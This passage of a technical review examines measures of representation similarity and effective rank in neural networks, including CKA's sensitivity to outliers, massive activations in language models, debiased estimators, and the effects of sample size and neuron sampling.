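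However, low rank is not always an adaptation to the task. Gowda and Mittal trained small networks on target functions whose rank varied from 1 to 64. The lowest effective rank inside a network did not correlate with the rank of the target (the coefficients were 0.008 for the stable rank and 0.004 for the entropy rank). Gowda and Mittal attribute the low ranks to depth and the type of nonlinearity.

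### Selective compression and the effect of averaging tokens

Haggi-Mani and Rish (2026), in *Rank Collapse, Fixed Points, and the Renormalization Group Structure*, tried to show that networks discard only irrelevant directions. They borrowed the idea from renormalisation, a method in physics that removes short-range detail step by step and keeps what matters at larger scales.

They trained residual networks with six blocks and no attention on random sequences of 16 symbols. In one kind of sequence, the influence of earlier symbols faded within about five steps. In the other, it lasted for about 31 steps. The networks had to predict masked symbols. Haggi-Mani and Rish measured the uncentred entropy rank with every token as a row, and the change in geometry between blocks as 1 − CKA:

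| Step between blocks | 0→1 | 1→2 | 2→3 | 3→4 | 4→5 | 5→6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short memory, rank after the step | 13.6 | 7.6 | 3.4 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Short memory, 1 − CKA | 0.253 | 0.266 | 0.292 | 0.034 | 0.011 | 0.077 |
| Long memory, 1 − CKA | 0.074 | 0.560 | 0.004 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.383 |

With short memory, the effective rank fell from 14.4 at the input to 1.7. With long memory, it stayed between about 8 and 11, even though two blocks changed the geometry considerably. Haggi-Mani and Rish conclude that the network preserves information relevant to prediction and compresses the rest.

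The experiment does not support that conclusion well. Without attention, the network processes each token separately, so it cannot use earlier symbols in either kind of sequence. Each masked position receives the same vector of zeros, and the loss covers only masked positions. The states of the visible tokens, whose rank Haggi-Mani and Rish measured, therefore never affect the loss. The rank of these states falls as a side effect of training the weights on the vector of zeros.

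The fall in effective rank might not mean that the tokens lost their differences. Between blocks 3 and 5, the effective rank of the uncentred states dropped from 3.4 to 2.2, while CKA, which centres the states, barely changed. The rank would drop with little change in CKA if a vector shared by all tokens grew, or if a direction that already dominated grew further.

The study gives clearer evidence about averaging over tokens. When Haggi-Mani and Rish averaged the 64 token states of each sequence before computing the rank, the long-memory network appeared to collapse by a factor of 6.5. When they used every token as a row, the factor was 1.0, meaning no collapse. They explain that slowly changing sequences spend much of their time in a few symbols, so their averages cluster into a few groups.

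This explains why the averaged states have a low rank, but not why the rank falls with depth, since the same sequences pass through every block. A shared vector that grows with depth could cause the fall. Averaging leaves such a vector at full size but shrinks the differences between tokens, to an eighth of their length if 64 tokens vary independently. The uncentred rank of the averages would then fall sooner than that of the tokens. Whatever the cause, the comparison shows that the rank of mean-pooled states can fall even when the rank of the token states does not.

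In *Relevant and Irrelevant*, Haggi-Mani and Rish added attention, which let the network use earlier and later symbols for prediction. On long-memory sequences, this lowered the loss, and the effective rank rose above the number of input dimensions at the first layer and remained high. On short-memory sequences, the loss was the same as before and the rank stayed low. This is better evidence that rank can depend on what a task requires, because the network could now use the context. However, the two kinds of sequence also differ in how varied their tokens are, so the difference in rank is not due to the task alone.

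### Falling rank in failed reasoning

*Student Guides Teacher* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes the related claim that a language model writing out a wrong line of reasoning becomes trapped in a low-dimensional set of hidden states. In this account, the rank falls over successive tokens at the final layer, rather than from layer to layer.

They computed the squared-entropy rank over a sliding window of 64 tokens in Qwen3-4B's solutions to difficult mathematics problems, and found that it fell as the solutions went on. This first analysis included only wrong answers longer than 4,000 tokens, so it could not show that falling rank was specific to failure. They compared the values with the model's 2,560 dimensions, but a centred window of 64 tokens cannot have a rank above 63.

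A second analysis, on problems from the 2025 AIME competition, included correct and shorter solutions. It compared the first 500 tokens of each solution with the last 500:

| Length of solution | Fall in rank, correct | Fall in rank, wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Under 4,000 tokens | 4.8% | 19.7% |
| Over 5,000 tokens | 13.1% | 27.0% |

Effective rank fell about 14 to 15 percentage points more in wrong solutions than in correct ones at both lengths, so length alone does not explain the difference. Repetition might explain it, because a solution that repeats the same phrases will have similar hidden states within a window, whether the repetition causes the failure or results from it. The wrong solutions may also come from harder problems. These data show an association between falling effective rank and wrong solutions, but they do not establish the direction of cause and effect.

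Wang and colleagues also tried to increase the variety of the states. They stopped a failed solution at several points, inserted eight tokens from a weaker model and let the original model continue. They chose the weaker model's suggestion that pointed furthest outside the dominant directions of the original model's states. On problems the original model had initially failed, the average share solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 26.7% with ordinary sampling to 45.9%.

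Most of this gain does not seem to depend on choosing tokens by direction. A control that restarted at the same points but selected steps with a reward model achieved much of it:

| Benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Reward model | Selection by direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 38.5% | 69.2% | 76.9% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.3% | 58.8% | 70.6% |
| MATH-500 | 33.7% | 41.0% | 45.9% |

The AIME percentages are consistent with sets of 13 and 17 problems. If so, the advantage over the reward model is one problem in the first set and two in the second. The results suggest that restarting a failed solution from an intermediate point is useful, but they are weak evidence that a low effective rank caused the failure.

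## Outliers and dominant directions

A few extreme examples can push linear CKA close to 0 or 1, even if the other examples don't change. The score falls if those examples are extreme in only one of the two layers and rises if they are extreme in both. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, give an exact formula for the case where the examples are extreme in only one layer.

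### Moving a group of examples away

They divide the examples of a centred activation matrix X into two groups. The first group, a share ρ of the examples, stays where it is. Every state in the second group moves by the same distance c in the same direction. As c grows, linear CKA between the original states and the new ones tends to

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/s · √PR

where m is the mean state of the unmoved group, s is the average squared length of the states in X, and PR is the participation ratio of X.

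The eigenvalue form of CKA explains this limit. When c is large, nearly all the variance of the new states lies along one principal component, which separates the moved examples from the unmoved ones. CKA then depends on how much of X's variance already lay between these two groups. This share is the product of the first two factors, so the limit is the share times √PR.

For example, the four-example layer with activations 3u₁ and u₂ has a participation ratio of 1.22. The gap between examples 1 and 2 and examples 3 and 4 accounts for 90% of its variance, and the gap between examples 1 and 3 and examples 2 and 4 accounts for the other 10%. CKA with the original layer tends to 0.99 as the first gap grows, but to 0.11 if the second grows instead.

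The formula also covers a single outlier. Only the distance between the groups matters after centring, so one can treat the outlier as the unmoved group. With 10,000 examples, ρ/(1 − ρ) is then 1/9,999. If the outlier started at a typical distance from the mean, the ratio of squared norms is 1. With a participation ratio of 25, the limit is then about 0.0005, even though the other 9,999 examples have not moved relative to one another.

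However, the outlier must be very far from the mean to lower CKA much. In this example, CKA is still 0.98 when the outlier is 20 times as far from the mean as a typical state. It falls to 0.70 at 45 times and 0.20 at 100 times, assuming the outlier lies in a direction along which the other states do not vary.

Such a move does not necessarily change what the network does. It has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are perpendicular to the direction of movement. A group can also move parallel to the boundary between two classes, in which case the same linear classifier still separates the classes with the same margins.

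Davari and colleagues tested this by drawing 10,000 points uniformly from each of two 1,000-dimensional unit cubes, with centres 1.1 apart, and moving one cluster in a random direction. CKA soon fell below 0.2 with the linear kernel and with RBF kernels whose bandwidths were 1 and 0.5 times the median distance. With a bandwidth of 0.2 times the median, CKA did not change, but a bandwidth that small pushes most scores towards 1 anyway. For the linear kernel, the formula gives a limit of 0.11, because the gap between the clusters initially accounts for only 0.4% of the variance.

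The low CKA score here would mislead anyone who wanted to know whether a classifier could still use the states, because the clusters are as easy to tell apart as before. CKA is still arguably right to fall, since the states used to differ in many small ways and now differ mainly in one large way. In the last hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 image classifier, moving one class without crossing the class boundaries similarly brought linear CKA close to 0, although a linear classifier could still classify more than 90% of the images from either set of states.

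### Heatmaps made to order

Davari and colleagues also changed the CKA heatmap of a network that had 85.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10. They trained it further with two losses, one that kept its outputs the same and one that penalised the difference between its heatmap and a chosen target. They reduced the weight of the second loss whenever validation accuracy fell too far.

| Target heatmap | Accuracy, linear CKA (%) | Accuracy, RBF CKA, σ = 0.8 (%) |
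|---|---|---|
| First and last layers similar | 85.4 | 85.5 |
| All layers similar | 85.5 | 85.4 |
| All layers dissimilar | 85.4 | 84.3 |

The RBF kernel did little to prevent manipulation of CKA. Making all layers dissimilar lowered accuracy by several points only when σ was 0.4, and accuracy then fell to 81.7%. With the linear kernel, Davari and colleagues produced CKA heatmaps shaped like a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot while keeping accuracy at or above 85.3%. They also made the heatmaps of three wide ResNet-34 networks match that of a thin one, which removed the patterns typical of wide networks and changed accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

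In the version of the network where all layers were similar, a plot of the last hidden layer shows that a set of images from a single class had moved far away from the rest. The losses did not require this shift, so the subset translation described in the theorem arose through training alone.

These experiments show that a heatmap does not determine how well a network works. They do not show that ordinary training produces misleading heatmaps, since ordinary training does not reward a particular CKA score. Davari and colleagues say they don't intend to cast doubt on linear CKA or earlier work with it, and that many applications may never encounter some of these transformations. They are more concerned about models whose training history is unknown, such as downloaded ones. However, outliers do arise without manipulation, such as the dominant images behind block structure in large ResNets.

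High CKA scores can also occur between layers that are not equally useful. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained network with one trained on random labels and an untrained one. The early layers of the three networks had fairly high CKA, but their filters looked very different, and linear classifiers trained on their states reached different accuracies.

### Small directions that a classifier needs

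Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, measured how much useful information a network can lose before CKA detects the loss. They deleted principal components from BERT's 768-neuron last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest, and tested how well a linear classifier could distinguish positive from negative sentences using what remained. Its accuracy was 80% with all components, compared with 50% for guessing.

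For each similarity measure, they noted when the distance between the original and reduced states first exceeded the distance between two BERT models trained from different random weights:

| Measure | Share of components deleted | Classifier accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA did not reflect the loss until only about 23 components remained, and by then the classifier had lost more than half of its accuracy above chance. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) reports a similar test on a ResNet-18 image classifier, with a CKA threshold of 99%. A participation ratio or stable rank would hardly have changed either, because both give almost no weight to directions with small singular values. High CKA together with a steady participation ratio is therefore weak evidence that a layer has preserved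 everything needed for the task.

PWCCA is so sensitive that it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two separately trained BERT models than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. CKA did better and distinguished layer 7 of one model from layers 4 and 10 of the other. Procrustes distance could separate layers only when they were four or five positions apart.

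Ding and colleagues then checked how well each distance predicts differences in accuracy. The table gives Spearman rank correlations for several sets of BERT models:

| What varies | Test | CKA | Procrustes | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run and layer | Sentiment | 0.905 | 0.890 | 0.829 |
| Training run and deleted components | Sentiment | 0.751 | 0.860 | 0.870 |
| Fine-tuning run | Misleading sentence pairs | 0.462 | 0.551 | 0.568 |
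| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Antonyms | 0.227 | 0.243 | 0.204 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning run | Numbers | 0.122 | 0.071 | 0.031 |

CKA ranked first when the layer varied, which is encouraging for comparisons across depth, but accuracy depended strongly on depth in these models, so any distance that grows with the gap between layers would do well. No measure was very useful on the last two tests.

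### Massive activations in language models

Many language models normally produce hidden states with a few extreme entries. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines a massive activation as an entry whose magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median is 0.2. A text has at most four, all in the same two residual-stream channels, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. They appear suddenly at layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30.

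The model depends on these four activations, but they contain almost no information about the text. When Sun and colleagues set them to zero, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five tasks fell from 69% to 37%. Setting them to their average values changed almost nothing. Sun and colleagues conclude that the activations work as fixed biases, constants that the model adds whatever the input.

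*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports the same stability in Qwen3-4B, where the affected token's hidden state keeps its length and direction through the middle layers and across inputs. If every token is a row of the activation matrix, these layers all have the same very large difference between a few tokens and the rest.

A small calculation shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose each text has 512 tokens and the first one always has the same long state, perpendicular to the others. The other tokens vary equally along 25 directions, and their variation in one layer is unrelated to that in the other. Linear CKA between the layers and the participation ratio of each layer would then be:

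| Length of first token's state ÷ length of the others | CKA | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.01 | 25.7 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 18.3 |
| 30 | 0.99 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.1 |

With a ratio of 30, two layers would have near-perfect similarity and very low effective rank even if their other 511 tokens were unrelated and used 25 directions. If only one of the two layers has the long states, the theorem on moved examples applies and CKA is low. In LLaMA2-7B, CKA should therefore drop at layer 2 and form a bright block from there to layer 30, even if the remaining tokens changed steadily.

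*LastOPD* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the larger Qwen3-4B, with and without the largest channels. The goal was to train the smaller model to imitate the larger one's hidden states. Before this training, linear CKA between the two models' middle layers already reached 0.99, although the smaller model solved 24.5% of the MATH-500 problems and the larger one 82.9%. CKA averaged 0.98 across the middle layers and varied little between pairs of layers.

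Yang and colleagues then removed the 1% of channels with the largest average magnitude, 20 in the small model and 25 in the large one. The best-matching layers moved closer to the same relative depth in both models, and the match between the last layers was only 0.38. When they mapped the small model's states into the large model's space, removing the channels lowered the cosine similarity between the two sets of states from 0.88 to 0.29, so most of the apparent agreement came from those channels.

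Training increased the agreement further without helping the model. When Yang and colleagues trained the small model only to match the hidden states, its MATH-500 accuracy rose to 46% within ten steps and then fell to 11%, while the cosine similarity kept rising from 0.97 to 0.98.

Massive activations also explain some of the low effective ranks in the middle of language models. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a lower bound on the largest singular value of a text's uncentred activation matrix:

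σ₁² ≥ M + αR

M is the squared length of the first token's state, R is the sum of the squared lengths of the others, and α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the others line up with the first. When all the states are projected onto the direction of the first, the squared projections add up to M + αR. The largest such sum for any direction is σ₁², so σ₁² is at least M + αR. If the first of 512 states has length 100 and the rest have length 1, M is 10,000 and R is 511. The top singular direction then holds at least 95% of the total squared length, and the stable rank is at most 1.05. Centring does not remove this effect, because the first token's state is still far from the mean.

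In six models, the entropy of the squared singular values dropped in the same layers in which the norm of the first token's state became extremely large. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested the connection in LLaMA3 8B by removing the first feedforward network's contribution to that token. The entropy then stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. They describe the entropy as normalised in some places and as measured in bits in others, so one cannot confidently convert it to an effective rank. The result is strong evidence that the low entropy comes mainly from one token, so low entropy does not imply that the other tokens' states have collapsed. Text-embedding tasks also work best at these depths, which is further evidence against such a collapse.

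How much outliers matter depends on the model and on which tokens a study includes. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models with such large values in their middle layers, just one or two components explained 50 to 90% of the variance there. In Llama-3-8B, the largest activations were only 30 to 40, and explaining the same share took hundreds of components. Such small activations are hard to reconcile with the very large first-token norms that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found in this model, unless the two studies used different tokens.

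*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) reports that one channel of Llama-3.1 holds 32% of the variance in the residual stream, but not at the token where the model determines its response. At that token, the participation ratio was 10.2 for the raw states and 14.2 after scaling every channel to the same variance, so the outlier made little difference.

### Removing tokens or channels

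The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) does this because mean pooling over all tokens had given cosines of about 1.000 for almost any two words, even random pairs. Centring would cancel the first token's contribution only if it were the same in every average. It is larger for shorter texts, so the largest difference between pooled states might simply reflect text length. Leaving out the first token is not enough in models such as LLaMA2-7B, which also have massive activations at punctuation marks.

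Another option is to remove the channels with the highest variance before computing CKA. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026), which studies how changes to a prompt affect a model's hidden states, removes the top five. That number is a judgement call and can affect the result. In artificial data from *Geometric Stability* (2026), removing only the leading principal component lowered linear CKA with the original data from 1.0 to 0.27. Removing channels also gives up invariance to rotation, because a rotated copy of the same states would have different channels.

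The removed channels may be essential to the model. *Layer Collapse in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that LLaDA-8B repeats itself endlessly when one outlier channel is removed, while removing the largest channel from Llama-3.1-8B lowers accuracy only slightly. When Yang and colleagues left the massive channels out of their training loss, final accuracy fell from 11.3% to 5.6%. A score computed without these channels better reflects how the rest of the state changes, but it doesn't describe the whole state. It is best to report scores with and without these channels and to fix the removal rule in advance.

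### Procrustes distance and nearest neighbours

Procrustes distance keeps all the channels but gives the largest directions less weight than CKA does. If the squared entries of each centred matrix sum to 1, the squared distance is 2 − 2B, where B is the sum of the singular values of YᵀX. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that B depends linearly on the variance of a principal component, whereas CKA depends on it quadratically. For the small layers X and Y, which share their large direction but not their small one, B is 0.90 and CKA is 0.99.

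This reduces the problem of massive activations but does not solve it. In the calculation with 512 tokens, when the first state is 30 times as long as the others, CKA is 0.99 and B would be about 0.64. When the first state is 100 times as long, B would be 0.95. Procrustes distance is therefore a better choice than CKA when moderately small directions matter, but it still needs a check for outliers.

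Manifold-approximated kernel alignment (MKA), a measure from Islam and colleagues, keeps only the k nearest neighbours of each example. It subtracts the distance to the closest neighbour from all k distances and scales the resulting similarities so that they add up to the same total for every example. A distant outlier therefore has no more weight than any other example.

They repeated the test with two clusters. As the clusters moved apart, RBF CKA fell even with a smaller bandwidth, but MKA settled at a constant, higher value. In a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, CKA showed the familiar block structure. With MKA, this structure was faint in the early layers and absent in the later ones, which suggests that neighbourhoods kept changing across layers that CKA rated as similar.

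MKA ranks below ordinary CKA on language models, and it has two other drawbacks. It is insensitive to the distance between clusters by design, so it would not detect a change in that distance even if the change affected later layers. It also needs to search for neighbours among all the examples, which takes a lot of computation for tens of thousands of tokens, whereas linear CKA can work from the much smaller table of neuron pairs.

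### How the neurons are organised

*Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) examines another limitation, which weighting directions differently does not fix. CKA, representational similarity analysis and Procrustes distance compare how layers arrange their examples, but they don't measure which neurons respond to which distinctions between those examples. For instance, rotating the small layer X by 45 degrees turns its neurons 3u₁ and u₂ into (3u₁ + u₂)/√2 and (3u₁ − u₂)/√2. Each neuron responded to one distinction before the rotation and responds to both afterward, but CKA between the two versions is exactly 1.

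Bertram and colleagues trained small convolutional networks to recognise handwritten digits. In half of them, an extra loss made neurons that preferred the same digit respond more alike, so that the neurons formed separate groups of specialists. To compare the organisation of two networks, they treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the stimuli, and used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which measures how well the distances within one set of points can match those within another. The scores below are similarities to ordinary networks, averaged over 20 training runs:

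| Measure | Ordinary networks | Networks with specialised neurons |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| Procrustes | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of neurons | 0.958 | 0.502 |

Both kinds of network classified about 98.5% of the digits correctly. On strongly blurred images, the specialised networks were less accurate (28.2% against 31.8%), which is weak evidence that the difference in organisation has practical consequences. The gap was not statistically significant at any single level of blur. The extra loss also changed how sharply neurons responded and how they connected to each other, and either change could have caused the gap.

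Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that CKA was not designed to show whether two networks use the same circuits, and that they have not yet validated their own measure against known circuit differences. A simpler check for two depths of one transformer is to correlate each residual-stream channel with itself at both depths. Because each channel keeps its identity from block to block, this shows directly whether the neurons have changed roles.

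## Sample size, neuron sampling and noise

Two unrelated layers can have a CKA close to 1 when there are few examples, even without outliers. The CKA expected by chance depends on the number of examples and on how many directions the states use.

### The chance level of linear CKA

Suppose that two layers X and Y are independent of each other, and that the states in each are Gaussian with mean zero and participation ratio r. Let t be the average squared length of a state in X. The entries of its Gram matrix K then follow a simple pattern:

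- The n diagonal entries are squared lengths, so each is about t.
- The other entries are dot products between different examples. They average zero, and their average square is the sum of the squared covariance eigenvalues, which is t²/r by the definition of r.

The same holds for the Gram matrix L of Y, with its own average squared length t′. In the sum of KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ, the off-diagonal products cancel on average because the layers are independent, but the n diagonal products are always positive and add up to about ntt′. The sum of Kᵢⱼ² is about nt² + n²t²/r, and likewise for L. Therefore

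CKA ≈ ntt′ / (tt′(n + n²/r)) = r/(n + r)

| Examples | Participation ratio | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 2,048 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 0.002 |
| 10,000 | 2,048 | 0.17 |

The rows with r = 2,048 describe a layer of 2,048 neurons whose states are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction. If the participation ratios r and r′ differ, the chance level is 1/√((1 + n/r)(1 + n/r′)). *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) gives this formula for isotropic states, for which r equals the number of neurons.

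Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, demonstrated the effect with random matrices. They compared a fixed matrix of 1,024 examples and 1,024 columns with others of 10 to 250,000 columns. The formula predicts that CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over this range, although the matrices are unrelated. A trend in CKA across layers can therefore come from a change in the layers' width or participation ratio.

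### Scores from a few dozen prompts

The same bias affects related layers. If the true CKA is c, the calculation above gives an expected score of (nc + r)/(n + r), a weighted average of c and 1. With 30 examples and r = 20, a true CKA of 0.5 gives an expected score of 0.7. Identical layers still score 1, so the bias mostly makes different layers look more similar than they are.

Williams and Tureci compared the iterations of a looped model using 30 prompts, the ordinary estimator and no shuffled baseline. Their scores ranged from 0.788 to 0.978. If the participation ratio were 20, the true values for the lowest and highest scores would be about 0.65 and 0.96. Chance alone would produce the lowest score only if the participation ratio were about 110, and the highest only if it were about 1,330. They do not report participation ratios, so the right correction is unknown.

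The bias could also create a false trend between iterations. Suppose the first two iterations both have a true CKA of 0.73 with the last one, and the participation ratio is 20 except at the second iteration, where it is 8. The expected score is 0.84 for the first iteration and 0.79 for the second. The dip that Williams and Tureci found under standard reinforcement learning was about this size, so it may reflect a temporary fall in participation ratio rather than a drift away from the final state.

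### Leaving out the diagonal

Since the chance level comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrices, the remedy is to leave the diagonal out. Let K̃ and L̃ be the uncentred Gram matrices with zeros on the diagonal. The unbiased estimator of HSIC, which Song and colleagues derived, is

HSIC₁ = [tr(K̃L̃) − 2·1ᵀK̃L̃1/(n − 2) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

The second and third terms do the centring while ensuring that only products of different examples count. Ordinary centring would bring the bias back, because each example contributes to the mean subtracted from it.

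Debiased CKA replaces HSIC with HSIC₁ in both the numerator and the denominator. For the four-example layers X and Y from earlier, it is 0.979, compared with 0.988 for ordinary CKA. The average over all shuffles of the rows falls from 0.41 to exactly 0. Individual shuffles can give negative scores, so a slightly negative debiased CKA is normal for unrelated layers. Debiased CKA still has a small bias because it is a ratio of estimates, even though each estimate is unbiased.

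Murphy and colleagues tested the correction by comparing the layers of two image classifiers with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) recordings of three people viewing 720 images. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for correctly paired images than for shuffled ones, and with magnetoencephalography recordings it did not differ between the two. Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for correctly paired fMRI data. It also showed early visual areas matching early layers and later areas matching later layers, a known pattern that ordinary CKA had hidden.

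### Averaging over minibatches

The activations of a large network on a whole dataset may not fit in memory. Nguyen and colleagues therefore split the dataset into minibatches, computed HSIC₁ in each, and averaged the numerator and the two denominator terms separately before dividing. They used batches of 256 images and went through the test set ten times, with a new random split each time.

The average of HSIC₁ over batches provably converges to its value for the full dataset, because HSIC₁ is itself an average over all sets of four different examples, and each set is equally likely to fall within a batch. The proof does not apply to ordinary HSIC, whose bias depends on the batch size. With r = 20 and batches of 256, the chance level would be 0.07 however many batches one averaged. The kernel must also be the same in every batch, so an RBF bandwidth should come from the whole dataset and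 not from each batch's median distance.

### How many examples are enough

*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* tests how many images are needed for similarity scores between vision models to stabilise, using ImageNet subsets with 1, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 40 images from each of 1,000 classes. Linear CKA and most RBF versions stabilised at 10,000 images, but RBF CKA with σ = 0.2 needed 30,000. A second test drew 500 random subsets for pairs of six models. Linear CKA varied little between subsets of 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with σ = 0.2 varied slightly more even with 30,000.

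The paper's explanation is that local similarities depend more on the details of particular images. The higher chance level at small bandwidths may also contribute.

These sample sizes do not suit every representation, because the number of examples needed rises with the participation ratio. With 10,000 examples, the chance level of ordinary linear CKA is 0.002 when the participation ratio is 20 but 0.09 when it is 1,000. It is safer to compute the score on half of the examples and then on all of them, and to collect more examples if the score changes.

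### Recording only some neurons

Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA has a different bias when researchers record only some of a layer's neurons. It is then too low. If a layer has participation ratio γ and one records Q of its neurons, all with equal variance, the expected score is approximately

true CKA / √((1 + (γ − 1)/Q)(1 + (γ′ − 1)/Q′))

where γ′ and Q′ belong to the other layer. For example, take two separate samples of 100 neurons from the same very large population, whose participation ratio is 100. The true CKA is 1, but the expected score is 0.50.

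This bias comes from the table of neuron pairs. The denominator of CKA compares a layer with itself, so it includes the product of each neuron with itself. The numerator has no such terms because it compares different neurons. Chun and colleagues correct the denominator by averaging only over pairs of different neurons and different examples, which in effect leaves out the diagonals of the neuron-pair and example-pair tables.

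They compared the ordinary, debiased and corrected CKA scores on electrode recordings from the visual cortex of two monkeys. Two separate sets of electrodes in the same region should have a CKA of 1. The ordinary and debiased scores were far too low and depended on the number of electrodes, whereas the corrected score was close to 1 even with few electrodes. Between the two animals, the corrected CKA was about 0.6 in the first visual area (V1), 0.45 in V4 and 0.3 in the inferior temporal cortex.

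Chun and colleagues also dispute, correctly, Murphy and colleagues' view that debiasing removes the dependence on the number of neurons. The remaining bias multiplies the true CKA. Random matrices have a true CKA of zero, so their debiased score is zero for any number of neurons, and testing on them could not have revealed the bias.

Researchers can usually record every neuron in an artificial network, and when they do, they should not use this correction. In the small layer X, for example, the two neurons are uncorrelated, so leaving out each neuron's product with itself would reduce ‖XᵀX‖² to zero. The correction becomes relevant if researchers save only a random subset of channels to reduce storage. If the subset is the same at two depths of a transformer, the numerator also contains products of a channel with itself and needs the same correction. Chun and colleagues' estimator covers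 this case, which arose when they compared repeated recordings from the same electrodes.

### Irrelevant noise

CKA can also be low between layers that contain the same useful information if one of them also contains something else. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, faced this problem when they trained networks to solve a task differently from a reference network. They planned to penalise similarity to the reference network, but a network could avoid a penalty on CKA by copying the reference solution and adding strong, irrelevant activity in its other neurons.

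They prove that with strong noise of this kind, ordinary linear CKA falls to at most about √(k/n), where k is the number of directions the reference states use. This is roughly the chance level for such a pair, so the score no longer reflects the shared solution.

Weaker noise has an effect that depends on how it is distributed. Suppose that two layers contain the same 20 independent signals, each with variance 1, and that one layer also has m noise neurons with variance v each. With many examples, the eigenvalue form of CKA gives 1/√(1 + mv²/20). The noise in the following table always has a total variance of 20, the same as the signals:

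| Noise neurons | Variance of each | CKA |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.22 |

The noisy layer is equally useful in all three cases, since the next layer can give the noise neurons zero weight. A looped model whose late iterations only add irrelevant activity could therefore have a low CKA between iterations without making any progress.

Linear regression can detect the shared signals if it predicts the clean layer from the noisy one. That prediction is perfect, whereas the reverse regression explains only about k/n of the variance in the noisy layer when the noise is strong. Qian and Pehlevan therefore penalised how well the new network predicted the reference network. The fit needs testing on new examples, because a regression with at least as many neurons as examples can usually fit any target perfectly.

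### The spectrum of a small sample

Sample size also limits the effective rank. A centred activation matrix for n prompts and d neurons has a rank of at most min(n − 1, d), because its columns sum to zero. With 30 prompts, the effective rank cannot exceed 29 under any definition.

The distortion starts well below this limit. For Gaussian states, the expected participation ratio of the sample is about (n − 1)r/(n − 1 + r):

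| True participation ratio | 30 examples | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 11.8 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 200 | 25.3 | 167 | 196 |
| 2,048 | 28.6 | 671 | 1,700 |

With 30 examples, a tenfold fall in the true value, from 2,048 to 200, would look like a fall of only 12%. A small sample can therefore hide a real concentration of the states. It can also make unconcentrated states look concentrated if someone compares the measured value with the number of neurons.

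Sample size also changes the shape of the spectrum. The true spectrum of isotropic states is flat. With 2,048 neurons and 30 examples, random-matrix theory predicts 29 singular values of similar size and then a drop to zero, which reflects only the number of examples. With about 2,048 examples, the values decline steadily to almost zero. Even with 10,000, the largest is about 2.7 times the smallest. Random variation makes the largest sample values too large and the smallest too small, so some decay appears even when the true spectrum is flat.

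### Tokens from the same text

Rows from the same text are not independent examples. Their tokens share a topic and style, and in a model with causal attention the later states depend on the earlier ones. Using every token as a row therefore does not fully solve the problem of a small sample, even though 30 texts of 512 tokens give 15,360 rows.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose that a share w of the variance in each layer is common to all T tokens of a text. Two tokens from the same text then have a positive dot product on average in both layers, even if the layers are unrelated. These pairs raise the chance level in the same way as the diagonal does. The formula r/(n + r) still holds approximately if one replaces n, the total number of tokens, with

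n_eff = n / (1 + (T − 1)w²)

If half of the variance is shared by tokens from the same text, the 15,360 tokens count as only about 119 independent examples. With r = 20, the chance level is then 0.14 instead of 0.001. Debiased CKA has almost the same chance level, because it leaves out only the product of each token with itself and keeps the products of different tokens from the same text. One could leave out all pairs from the same text, or take one token from each of many texts. Mean pooling also gives one row per text, but the pooling itself can lower the effective rank.

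Long texts cause a similar problem for the spectrum. The differences between the average states of 30 texts span at most 29 directions, however many tokens each text has. More tokens per text improve the estimate of variation within texts, but measuring how widely the model separates different inputs requires more texts.

### Baselines and resampling

The shuffled-pair baseline from the bandwidth sweep also works here, because reordering the rows of one layer leaves both spectra unchanged. For token states, the shuffle should move whole texts of equal length and keep the tokens within each text in order. Shuffling individual tokens would destroy the similarity within texts and make the baseline too low.

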